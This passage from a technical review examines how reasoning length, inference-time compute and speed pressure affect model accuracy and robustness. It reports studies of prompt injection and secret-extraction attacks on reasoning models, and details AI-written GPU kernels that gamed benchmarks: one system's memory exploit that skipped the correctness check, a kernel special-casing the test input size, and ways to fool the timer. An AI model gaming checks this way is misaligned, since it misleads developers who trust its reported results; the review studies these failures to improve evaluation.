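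The clearest comparison is in *Apriel-Reasoner*, where Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model twice with the same data and method, changing only the length penalty. Both penalties start only when an answer comes close to the limit of about 16,000 tokens, then rise steadily. One applies equally to every question. The other is multiplied by the question's solve rate when the answer is right, and applies in full when it is wrong.

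| Penalty | AIME 2025 | Tokens per AIME answer | GPQA | General knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.3% | 16,600 | 68.8% | 76.4% | 61.4% |
| Same for every question | 71.7% | 11,100 | 68.9% | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| Scaled by solve rate | 78.3% | 11,300 | 69.8% | 77.3% | 70.8% |

On AIME 2025, the models trained with the scaled and fixed penalties wrote answers of almost the same average length, but the scaled-penalty model's accuracy was 6.6 points higher. On the hardest AIME problems, it scored 22%, against 10% for the fixed-penalty model. Accuracy therefore depends on how the penalty is designed as well as how much it shortens answers. Pardinas and colleagues caution that the test has only 30 problems. They also used the fixed-penalty model's scores to decide which problems were hardest, so chance alone would make the scaled-penalty model look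 somewhat better on them.

He and colleagues dropped the assumption that hard questions always need longer answers. Their method splits each group of attempts into a shorter and a longer half and compares their accuracy. It penalises length if the shorter half did better, rewards length if the longer half did better, and ignores length if they tied. On the hard question in the worked example, where only a full attempt succeeded, it would reward length. If all attempts failed, it would ignore length. With this method, Qwen3-4B averaged 57.4% on four mathematics tests, compared with 54.8% after training on correctness alone, and used 11% fewer tokens.

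### When a rare case looks easy

These remedies help when a question is recognisably hard, but some rare cases look like common ones. Suppose someone asks how many days passed between 28 February and 1 March 1900. This looks like any other question about a leap year, and a model that treats 1900 as one, as Lotus 1-2-3 did, will quickly answer two instead of one.

If this question is in the training data, its solve rate is a useful measure of difficulty, because the quick attempts fail and the penalty on length relaxes. Answer length is a less reliable measure, since the model's answers are short. But the solve rate is available only during training, when a program can check attempts against the right answer. In use, the length of the model's reasoning depends on the question alone. If similar-looking questions were easy in training, the model has learned to answer them briefly.

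Suppose one such question in 1,000 contains an exception, and a 200-token check always catches it. Under the plain penalty with a 10,000-token maximum, the check lowers the reward by 0.02 on every question and raises it by only 0.001 on average, so training favours dropping it. Scaling the penalty by the solve rate changes little, because the model solves the other 999 questions almost every time and so incurs nearly the full penalty on them. The penalty for checking is small only on the exceptional question, which the model cannot recognise without checking.

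A very small penalty per token does not solve this. At β = 10^(−7), the value that Xiang and colleagues used, the penalty for the check is only 0.00002, far less than the 0.001 the check gains. But on an ordinary question every attempt is right, so the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference. If half the attempts include the check and all are otherwise equally long, those with the check have an advantage of −1 and those without it +1. The exceptional question produces the opposite advantages. Training then pushes against the check 999 times for each time it pushes in favour, however small the penalty. If the attempts also varied by about 1,000 tokens for other reasons, the ordinary questions would still outweigh the exceptional one by about 100 to one.

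A limit on length could do less harm than a penalty per token. In Liu and colleagues' training recipe, every right answer under 4,000 tokens earns the same reward, and groups in which all attempts are right do not affect training. A 200-token check would therefore not lower the reward on questions with short answers, and training on the exceptional questions that need the check would favour keeping it. On questions whose answers are close to the limit, the check could still push a right answer over it.

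Training models to give shorter answers seems to remove checks. Xiang and colleagues counted phrases that indicate different kinds of reasoning. As answers shrank to 49% of their original length, phrases such as "check" and "verify" fell from 7.1 to 2.4 per answer, and signs of changing course, such as "wait", fell from 34.9 to 13.3. Both fell by more than the text as a whole. In the experiments by Bian and colleagues, the word "Wait" became 86% less frequent while average accuracy rose, so many of the lost checks were probably unnecessary on those tests. Word counts cannot show whether the other lost checks would have caught a rare error, and none of these experiments tested this by including exceptions among familiar-looking questions.

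## Giving a trained model more time to reason

Training with a length penalty changes a model's weights, so it can affect more than the length of the reasoning. Researchers can also keep the weights fixed and vary inference-time compute, the computation a trained model spends on one answer. More time should correct an error on an unusual input if the model simply ran out of time, but it may not help if training never taught the model a rule that covers the input.

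### More reasoning against attacks

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, ran this experiment on OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini and a version of o1 that accepts images. They requested different amounts of reasoning and did not train the models against the attacks. Their main measure was the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted. They used four types of task:

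- In mathematics, the attacker controlled a passage that the model had instructions to ignore, and tried to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42.
- In web browsing, a page with the right answer also contained planted instructions to output a certain word.
- In tests of rules and safety policies, the attacker tried to get a response that broke them.
- In image recognition, the attack succeeded if the model named the wrong object.

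On the mathematical tasks, longer attacks worked better, but the success rate for attacks of any given length fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The success rate also reached zero in most of the browsing tests. When the attacker wanted the right answer multiplied by 7, the success rate rose at first with reasoning time, probably because a model with very little time could not carry out the attacker's instruction either.

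Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, but the three middle levels hardly differed (15.6 to 16.8).

More time did not help when the rules were ambiguous. Attackers could rephrase a harmful request to look like a request for general information, which the model could answer without clearly breaking its policy. Zaremba and colleagues also found a prompt that got o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to attack.

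More time to reason helped on average, but very long reasoning could also be a bad sign. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of attempts with the most reasoning than on attempts of median length. The researchers suspect that the model was stuck in unproductive loops.

### Visible and hidden reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a reasoning budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the budget, the program made it answer, and if it stopped early, the program added the word "Wait" to keep it going.

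The table gives approximate examples. In the last row, a response counts as a failure if the unwanted content appears anywhere in the reasoning, whatever the final answer is.

| Test | Model | Attacks resisted with 100 tokens | With 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions, judged by the answer | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Attempts to extract a secret, judged by the answer | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
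| Harmful requests, judged by the answer | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
| Planted instructions, judged by the reasoning | R1-Qwen-14B | 90% | Under 20% |

The first three rows agree with the OpenAI results. The reversal in the last row has a simple explanation. If each token has a chance p of containing something harmful, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p at 1 in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

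The reversal does not mean that longer reasoning made the answers worse. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker who plants instructions usually wants to change the answer, so mentioning them in the reasoning may do no harm. But a secret key that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem if the model can take actions while it reasons. In a simulation of such a system, one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

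### Inputs far from the training data

Extra reasoning did much less against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, note that in the OpenAI experiments, the highest level of reasoning reduced how often one set of altered images fooled the model from 46% to 39%. They propose that extra compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data.

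To test this, the researchers compared three related vision-language models: one with no training on altered images, one with light training and one with extensive training. An attacker with access to the weights changed an image slightly in each round until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. The prompt contained an instruction that countered the attack, and the researchers repeated this instruction up to five times as a crude way of adding computation. The table shows the average number of rounds the attacker needed.

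| Training on altered images | Pixel changes up to 6%: no instruction → five repeats | Pixel changes up to 25%: no instruction → five repeats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 → 7.0 | 6.2 → 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8 → 27.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 |
| Extensive | No success in 100 rounds | 25.4 → 63.2 |

The extensively trained model gained most, as the hypothesis predicts. The lightly trained model gained 8.4 rounds against small changes but only 2.5 against large ones, which were further from its training data, though the relative gains were similar (45% and 37%). Repeating an instruction adds emphasis as well as computation, and stating it once gave the extensively trained model 25 of its 38 extra rounds.

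A second experiment tested ordinary written reasoning on 200 images, both in their original form and altered to fool other models. On the originals, reasoning raised accuracy by 9.5 to 12.5 points for all three models. On the altered images, the two models with special training gained about as much as before (9.5 and 11.0 points), while the model without it gained only 6.5 points, down from 12.5. The difference between 6.5 and 9.5 points is only six images, so this is modest evidence that special training helps preserve the gain. But two much larger models without special training (72 and 90 billion parameters) also gained only 5.0 and 0.5 points on altered images.

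One example suggests that more reasoning can correct a poor guess but cannot recover an object that is missing from the description. The model without special training described an altered photograph of a coot, a black water bird, as a person swimming. When the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet that description and asked what the picture showed, Claude chose "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. The extensively trained model's description mentioned a black bird. Given that description, Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning and the right one with more.

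If the hypothesis is right, extra reasoning time helps least on the inputs furthest from the training data, where a shortcut is also most likely to fail. Extra search in Go has a similar limit. But McDonald and colleagues measured distance from the training data mainly by deliberate changes to pixels. They did not test whether extra reasoning also helps less on natural inputs that were rare in training.

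### Irrelevant text and shorter reasoning

In ordinary use, the length of a model's reasoning depends partly on what else is in the prompt. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models the same problems alone and alongside irrelevant material, such as passages from Shakespeare. On MATH-500, a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer passages by 50%. On 400 olympiad-level problems, a long passage cut the model's reasoning from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%.

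To see where accuracy fell, the researchers ran 30 of these problems 50 times each on two other models. Accuracy fell mostly on problems of medium and high difficulty. A length penalty has a similar effect, but here the link between length and accuracy is only a correlation, because the researchers varied the surrounding text, which could shorten the reasoning and separately make it less effective.

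Several of the study's results suggest that reasoning length is only part of the cause. On GPQA, an earlier unrelated exchange shortened Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning by 74%, but accuracy fell by less than one point. When Gemma 4 31B had to check its finished reasoning on the olympiad problems, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the irrelevant text still in the prompt, and to 71.8% without it.

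They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with irrelevant text. Afterward, a long unrelated conversation shortened its reasoning by only 9%, compared with 40% before. Accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%, about as much as before the training, even though the reasoning was close to its normal length.

### Questions on which longer reasoning does harm

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed questions on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. In one set, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on the questions with probabilities and to about 80% on those with code. It often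 reached the simple answer while reasoning, then returned to the irrelevant details.

OpenAI's o3 was more stable when the distraction was probabilities, and it improved with longer reasoning when the distraction was code and the researchers set the reasoning level. The effect of longer reasoning therefore depends on the model as well as the question. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high with longer reasoning. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

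In another task, models had to predict grades from several features. With more time to reason, some models moved from a sensible initial assumption to a statistical shortcut, relying on features that looked plausible but predicted poorly. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected the problem, probably because they showed which features mattered.

Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length by requesting a certain amount of reasoning and by comparing answers of different lengths that a model gave to the same question. The two methods could give conflicting results on logic puzzles. Claude Opus 4 improved when the researchers requested more reasoning, but its naturally longer answers were less accurate. As with the Qwen3 answers of different lengths, the extra text may result from a mistake rather than cause it.

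Training can change whether longer reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made an untrained audio model perform worse and did not clearly help after standard reinforcement learning. After training that rewarded the reasoning process as well as the answer, accuracy rose as reasoning got longer, peaking at 76.5%. Adding a penalty for unproductive reasoning raised the peak to 77.1%, reached with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

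### Running a network for more steps than in training

Some networks reason by repeating the same block of layers instead of writing text. A developer can train such a network with a few repetitions, called loops, and then run it with more loops on harder problems.

In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified transformer that predicts which points in a network of links are connected. Each loop triples the distance over which it can follow links. After training with three loops on chains of four points, it correctly classified every pair of points in two separate chains of 16 points when run for six loops. Too few loops made it miss connections, while too many made it predict false ones between the two chains.

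The second error comes from a small bias. Training with K loops leaves some chains incompletely processed, and the network reduces its average error by slightly weakening the signal that tells separate groups apart. If a share q of this signal remains after K loops, the share after T loops is

q^((3^T − 1)/(3^K − 1)).

With K = 3 and q = 0.99, about 75% remains after six loops, 43% after seven and 8% after eight, so a bias that has little effect in training has a large effect when the network runs for longer.

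Yang and colleagues compared two, three and four training loops on the same random graphs and found that training with more loops widened the useful range. This comes close to directly testing how limiting sequential steps during training affects robustness. However, the results concern graphs that are hard because information must travel far, rather than rare inputs. Training with more loops can also take much more computation.

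*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) trained several kinds of repeating network for 16 steps and then ran them for up to 128. It measured whether each network's internal state settled, drifted away or stayed close to the boundary between the two.

| Network and task | Accuracy at an earlier point | Accuracy after more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Settling, on harder Sudoku puzzles than in training | 19% (16 steps) | 34% (best later result) |
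| Near the boundary, on addition with longer chains of carrying | 95% (32 steps) | 5% (128 steps) |

Drifting networks generally lost accuracy as they ran longer. When the researchers removed a training term that penalised movement in the final step, the Sudoku network began to drift and its accuracy on the harder puzzles fell from 34% to 3%.

Further steps cannot change the answer once the total remaining movement is smaller than the distance to a different answer. But a network can settle on a wrong answer. A version without built-in links between Sudoku rows, columns and boxes settled more strongly than any other version, yet solved none of the harder puzzles.

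Settling is also the wrong goal for some tasks. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that a model simulating a row of cells has to change its state at every step. Success can also depend on luck in training. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), some looped networks added binary numbers far longer than those in training, while others with the same design failed on numbers only slightly longer.

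### When more time repairs a shortcut

A simple model can account for both the gains and the losses. Suppose that each round of reasoning corrects a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability h. After many rounds, accuracy approaches

c / (c + h).

More time helps if accuracy starts below this level and does harm if it starts above it. The numbers in the table are invented.

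| Type of input | c | h | Accuracy at first | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but hard | 0.30 | 0.01 | 60% | 96% | 97% |
| Far from the training data | 0.01 | 0.01 | 40% | 42% | 50% |
| Easy, with distracting details | 0.30 | 0.05 | 99% | 86% | 86% |

For c to be high, the model needs the relevant information and a better method than the shortcut. In the altered photograph, the bird is missing, so the model lacks that information. A clear goal also matters, since reasoning about an ambiguous rule may not reveal which answer is right. To keep h low, the process has to preserve a right answer once it has found one, as the settling networks did.

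A model most clearly needs extra time when a task requires more sequential steps than the network can take in one pass. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to combine a series of rearrangements. The transformers that wrote down each intermediate result solved inputs of every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased that text before the answer. On MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the reasoning lowered the accuracy of larger open models by 52 to 82 points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did. The extra steps therefore helped because of the results they recorded.

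The model also has to use the extra time on the inputs that need it. Extra reasoning helps with the question about 28 February and 1 March 1900 if the model knows the rule for century years but would otherwise answer too quickly to apply it. A model that has learned only to divide the year by 4 can repeat the calculation many times and still answer two days.

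## Programs that optimisers wrote to run fast

Networks usually learn shortcuts while being trained for accuracy, so the effect of pressure for speed is hard to isolate. A program optimiser is explicitly meant to increase speed. It takes a working program and looks for a faster one that gives the same results. A tester can then compare the two programs' answers on any input, including inputs the optimiser never tried.

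### Skipping part of the work

Many programs repeat a block of instructions, called a loop, once for each item of data. Loop perforation speeds up a program by running only some of the repetitions, such as every second one. *Managing performance vs. accuracy trade-offs with loop perforation* (Sidiroglou-Douskos, Misailovic and colleagues, 2011) reported that this typically made programs more than twice as fast, and in some cases seven times as fast, while changing their results by less than 10%.

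Whether skipping is safe depends on what the loop computes. Suppose a program reads 1,000 temperatures, of which 999 are 20 degrees and one is 520. The true average is 20.5. A perforated loop that reads every second value gets either 20 or 21, an error of about 2.4%. But if the loop finds the highest temperature, it has a 50% chance of missing the 520 and reporting 20.

Sidiroglou-Douskos and colleagues therefore included a testing phase to find critical loops, which have to run in full. Such tests cover only the inputs that someone runs. SciTechDaily reports that engineers were sceptical of methods like this because they could not rule out a catastrophic failure. It also reports that Martin Rinard, one of the researchers, later developed a mathematical framework for reasoning about such programs.

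### Searching with tests, then proving the result

A superoptimiser searches for the fastest sequence of instructions that does the same job as a given program. Eric Schkufza and colleagues introduced one called STOKE in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012). It makes random changes to a program and tends to keep those that reduce a cost, which *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives as

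cost = ω_e × error + ω_p × running time,

where the two weights ω set the importance of correctness and speed. This has the same form as the earlier objective with λ. STOKE can measure the error by running test cases, which is quick but defines correctness only partially.

Suppose the original program has a separate step for an input of zero. A random 64-bit number is zero about once in 18 billion billion draws, so random tests almost never include it. Deleting the step makes the program faster and causes no errors in the tests, so the search will favour the deletion no matter how heavily it weights correctness.

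A second step is therefore necessary, in which a symbolic validator turns both programs into logical formulas and a solver looks for any input on which their outputs differ. If the solver finds one, for example zero, the optimiser can add it to the tests and search again. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the faster program is safe to use, provided that the formulas describe the instructions correctly. If the solver can't decide, the user keeps the original program, so the procedure, like an errorless scheme, may give no answer rather than a wrong one.

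### Language models that write GPU code

Most AI systems run on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once. A program for a GPU is called a kernel, and writing a fast one takes considerable expertise. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write fast kernels. In each of its 250 tasks, a model gets a calculation written in PyTorch, a standard AI software library, and must write a faster kernel that does the same thing. When the benchmark was released, the best models wrote correct code that matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

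The original KernelBench check ran each kernel on five random inputs, all of the same size, and compared its answers with PyTorch's, allowing for small rounding differences.

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that did much better. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models wrote several versions of a kernel, which the system tested and timed. The system then showed the models up to five correct versions, from slowest to fastest, and asked for better ones. The reported kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks and 50 times or more on a few. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speed-ups as high as 10 to 100 times.

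Some of those results were false. In a statement quoted in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said that its system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and apologised. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes an exploit of this kind:

1. The tester runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the right answer in memory.
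2. The new kernel does no calculation.
3. The tester reads the kernel's answer from the same part of memory and finds the one that PyTorch left there.

In September 2025, the company published corrected figures in a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A new version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding tasks with design flaws reduced the average to 1.49 times.

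### Three ways to get a high score

A kernel can achieve a large measured speed-up in three ways:

- It can be a sound optimisation, which does less work and still gives the right answer for every permitted input.
- It can leave out work that the tested inputs don't need, and so fail on other inputs.
- It can fool the measurement. The memory exploit fools the correctness check. To fool the timer, a kernel can do its calculation in one queue of GPU work while the tester times another.

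Only code that fails on untested inputs is a statistical shortcut. Code that exploits a flaw in the measurement may not do the task even on the tested inputs, so its failures don't depend on rare conditions.

The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 mixes these cases. One excluded task had a kernel 124 times as fast as PyTorch. The task included softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Each list contained only one number, so the share was always 1 and the kernel could use a constant. Lange and colleagues call this cheating, but the task was badly designed, because the constant is correct for every ordinary input.

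Another kernel was 51 times as fast at multiplying a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary one. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the general method takes about 69 billion multiplications, but nearly all of them involve a zero, so 17 million are enough. The shortcut is sound, but the code that Lange and colleagues print has an error. It handles 128 columns at a time, and if the width isn't a multiple of 128, it writes zeros past the end of a row, where they can overwrite the start of the next one. Checking the position before writing would prevent this, but according to a comment in the code, the kernel skips that check to avoid a branch, a choice between instructions that can slow down a GPU. No test at a width of 4,096 could reveal the error, because 4,096 is a multiple of 128.

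### Code that is right only for the tested values

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, give a simpler example from the model GPT-5.5. The task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1. In outline, the model's code was:

```
if the input has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns:
    return the input unchanged
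otherwise:
    replace every negative number with 0
```

The size in the first line is the size of the test input. The kernel passed the original check with a reported speed-up of 374 times, the largest in the study, but it gives wrong answers for negative numbers at that size. Tests at other sizes would not catch this because the code uses a correct method for them, so a tester has to keep the size the same and change the values.

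A rough calculation would also have shown that the 374-fold speedup over PyTorch was implausible. The input holds 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, and the chip in the study can move about 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so reading the numbers and writing the results takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. PyTorch would have to take about a second for a kernel to be 374 times as fast. The Stanford lab measured about 7 milliseconds for its ReLU task on a similar chip.

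Checking the input's size takes almost no time, but checking it for negative numbers before returning it would have meant reading every number, which takes half of the 2.7 milliseconds. The 374-fold speed-up was therefore possible only without the check that would have made the code safe.

Some shortcuts of this kind are common programming mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel had to calculate a variance, which measures how widely numbers are spread. The safe method reads the data twice, first to find the mean and then to average the squared distances from it. The kernel used a formula that needs one reading:

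variance = average of the squares − square of the average.

The two methods are equal in exact arithmetic, but the kernel stored numbers to only about seven digits. For the numbers 10,000.1 and 10,000.3, the variance is 0.01. The average of the squares is 100,004,000.05 and the square of the average is 100,004,000.04. Both round to 100,004,000, so the one-reading formula gives 0. The kernel passed the original tests, but its largest error was 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues tripled the inputs, so the faster method was less robust here. They say models consistently use this formula because it needs less memory traffic.

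Other errors depend on the size of the input. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) examined a softmax kernel that works on blocks of fixed length. If a row doesn't fill its block, the kernel fills the empty places with 0 instead of minus infinity. Softmax raises e to the power of each number, and e⁰ is 1, so every empty place adds 1 to the total that softmax divides by. In a row of three zeros in a block of four, each zero then gets a share of 1/4 instead of 1/3.

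This kernel passed all 10 tests on regular sizes but failed 6 of 10 on deliberately awkward sizes. In all, nine kernels with errors passed a check at one fixed size but failed Sarkar's wider tests, while 15 correct kernels passed both. Sarkar planted the errors, so the result measures how well the tests work, not how often language models make such mistakes. The wrong filler value also doesn't save any time.

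### What stricter tests found

Zhang and colleagues tested kernels from seven models on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. On 35 of the 250 tasks (14%), at least one model had a kernel that passed the original test but failed the stricter ones. Of these 35 tasks, 26 were among the 100 single-operation tasks. They also cite *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which used a language model to write extra test cases and found that KernelBench had overstated correctness on single-operation tasks by 31%. According to that paper, some tasks can't reveal errors with the original inputs. If every input is between 0 and 1, for example, a kernel that subtracts 2 and then applies ReLU should always output zero.

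After Zhang and colleagues' corrections, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 times to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. No other model did better. Most of the fall came from a fairer comparison. The original benchmark had left out the one line of code that lets PyTorch use faster circuits for multiplying matrices. On tasks that combine several operations, adding this line alone reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests reduced it only slightly further, to 0.85. On single operations, the stricter tests mattered more, lowering the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the line was added.

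Two language models acting as judges both flagged six of the 453 kernels that passed the stricter tests and still beat PyTorch. The researchers decided that two of these were legitimate and four were not. One of the four averaged errors over a large table 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch, but it matched the target values to rows instead of columns. With random data, both methods give almost the same average, so the kernel passed all four tests. But if both rows of a table are 0.9 and 0.1, and the targets are 1 and −1, the right answer is 0.6 and the kernel's method gives 1.0.

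Another of the four kernels seems nearly sound. It multiplies a long row of numbers, recording the product at each step, and stops when the product reaches zero. All later products are then zero too, unless the row contains an infinity or an invalid value. If every number is finite, unusual inputs can slow this kernel but can't make its results wrong.

Another study from July 2026, *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, reported 683 failures. Most were easy to detect, and just over half never produced a program that could run. But 257 (37.6%) ran normally and returned an answer of the right size with the wrong values, which a user would notice only by checking the numbers.

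### Large speed-ups that held up

Some of the largest speedups come from correct programs. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, that was 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch and used about half the memory. PyTorch did the calculation in seven steps, reading and writing all the numbers at each step. The new kernel read each number once, did all the arithmetic and wrote the result. It passed all four of Zhang and colleagues' tests with errors below 0.00001.

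GELU treats each number separately, so a tester could use a GPU to check its arithmetic on every possible 32-bit value, about 4.3 billion in all. This would not cover every input size, and it would be infeasible for a function that combines just two 64-bit numbers.

Three other tasks can be checked with a short proof instead of tests. One takes the largest number in each row, subtracts the mean of that single number, and applies GELU. The mean of a single number is the number itself, so the subtraction always gives zero, and GELU of zero is zero. GPT-5.5 returned zeros on all three tasks and was 34, 71 and 235 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues removed these tasks because they reveal little about skill in writing kernels, but the answers were right. A large speed-up is therefore poor evidence that a program is wrong, unless it exceeds what the hardware can do.

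### How choosing the fastest program selects errors

Choosing programs for speed can make errors more common even if models rarely write faulty code. Suppose one attempt in 20 leaves out a necessary step, passes the tests anyway and runs faster than any correct version, while all other attempts are correct. A developer who keeps the fastest program that passes will keep a faulty one whenever the attempts include one. The last column shows the results if better tests reduce the share of faulty attempts that pass to one in 200.

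| Attempts | Chance that the winner is faulty (1 in 20) | Chance that the winner is faulty (1 in 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% |

If the developer instead chose at random among the programs that passed, the chance would stay near 5% or 0.5%, however many attempts there were. Selecting for speed raises it, but only because the tests have a gap. With complete tests, the same selection would produce the fastest correct program.

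Faulty code can appear without much pressure to score highly. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports two kernels that output only zeros and passed because the right answers were smaller than the permitted error. Neither kernel came from training or search that rewarded high scores. According to the paper, people may be tempted to use such a benchmark as a training reward, which would favour kernels like these.

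Knowing the tests also affects the code that models write. When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and settings from the instructions and had the models write new code, the four doubtful kernels that had passed their tests did not reappear. None of these studies varied only the reward for speed while keeping the tests the same, so they don't measure how much of the faulty code comes from speed pressure.

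### The limits of verification

Proof removes the gap that testing leaves where proof is possible, as with STOKE's short programs. Proof is harder for GPU kernels, partly because a correct kernel seldom gives exactly the same answer as PyTorch. Computers round after each addition, so adding a million numbers in a different order changes the last few digits. The tester has to allow some error, and there may be no single limit that suits every task.

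Language models can help check code, but they cannot replace proof. The checkers that Lange and colleagues built were right about numerical errors in 73% of cases. Zhang and colleagues' two judges both flagged six kernels as suspicious, but one flagged another 34 and the other a different eight.

Zhang and colleagues allowed errors of up to 0.001. When they lowered the limit to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, largely because the stricter limit rejected valid kernels that add numbers in a different order. These kernels were mostly slow, so excluding them raised the model's average speed-up from 0.90 to 1.25, although no kernel had become faster. However, the looser limit also accepts a kernel that outputs only zeros on any task where the right answers are all smaller than 0.001.
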